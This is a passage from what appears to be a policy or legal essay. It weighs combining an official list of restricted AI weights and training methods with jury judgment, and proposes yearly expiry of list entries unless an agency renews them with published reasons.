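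The combination has the weaknesses of both parts. No one could be punished over a danger missing from the list until officials added it, and a researcher working close to a listed entry would still have to guess how jurors would judge the detail, the equivalents and the harm. Two juries could disagree about the same algorithm. The jury would add protection against exaggerated claims of danger for both weights and training methods. This would make the law on weights only slightly less clear, but the law on training methods would remain hard to predict.

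Congress could make the list less likely to grow too long by having each entry expire after a year unless the agency renewed it and published its reasons. The agency would then have to check regularly whether public models had caught up with the restricted capability. It could not always publish its full reasons without revealing the secret, as the outsiders showed when they studied the NSA's guidance in December.
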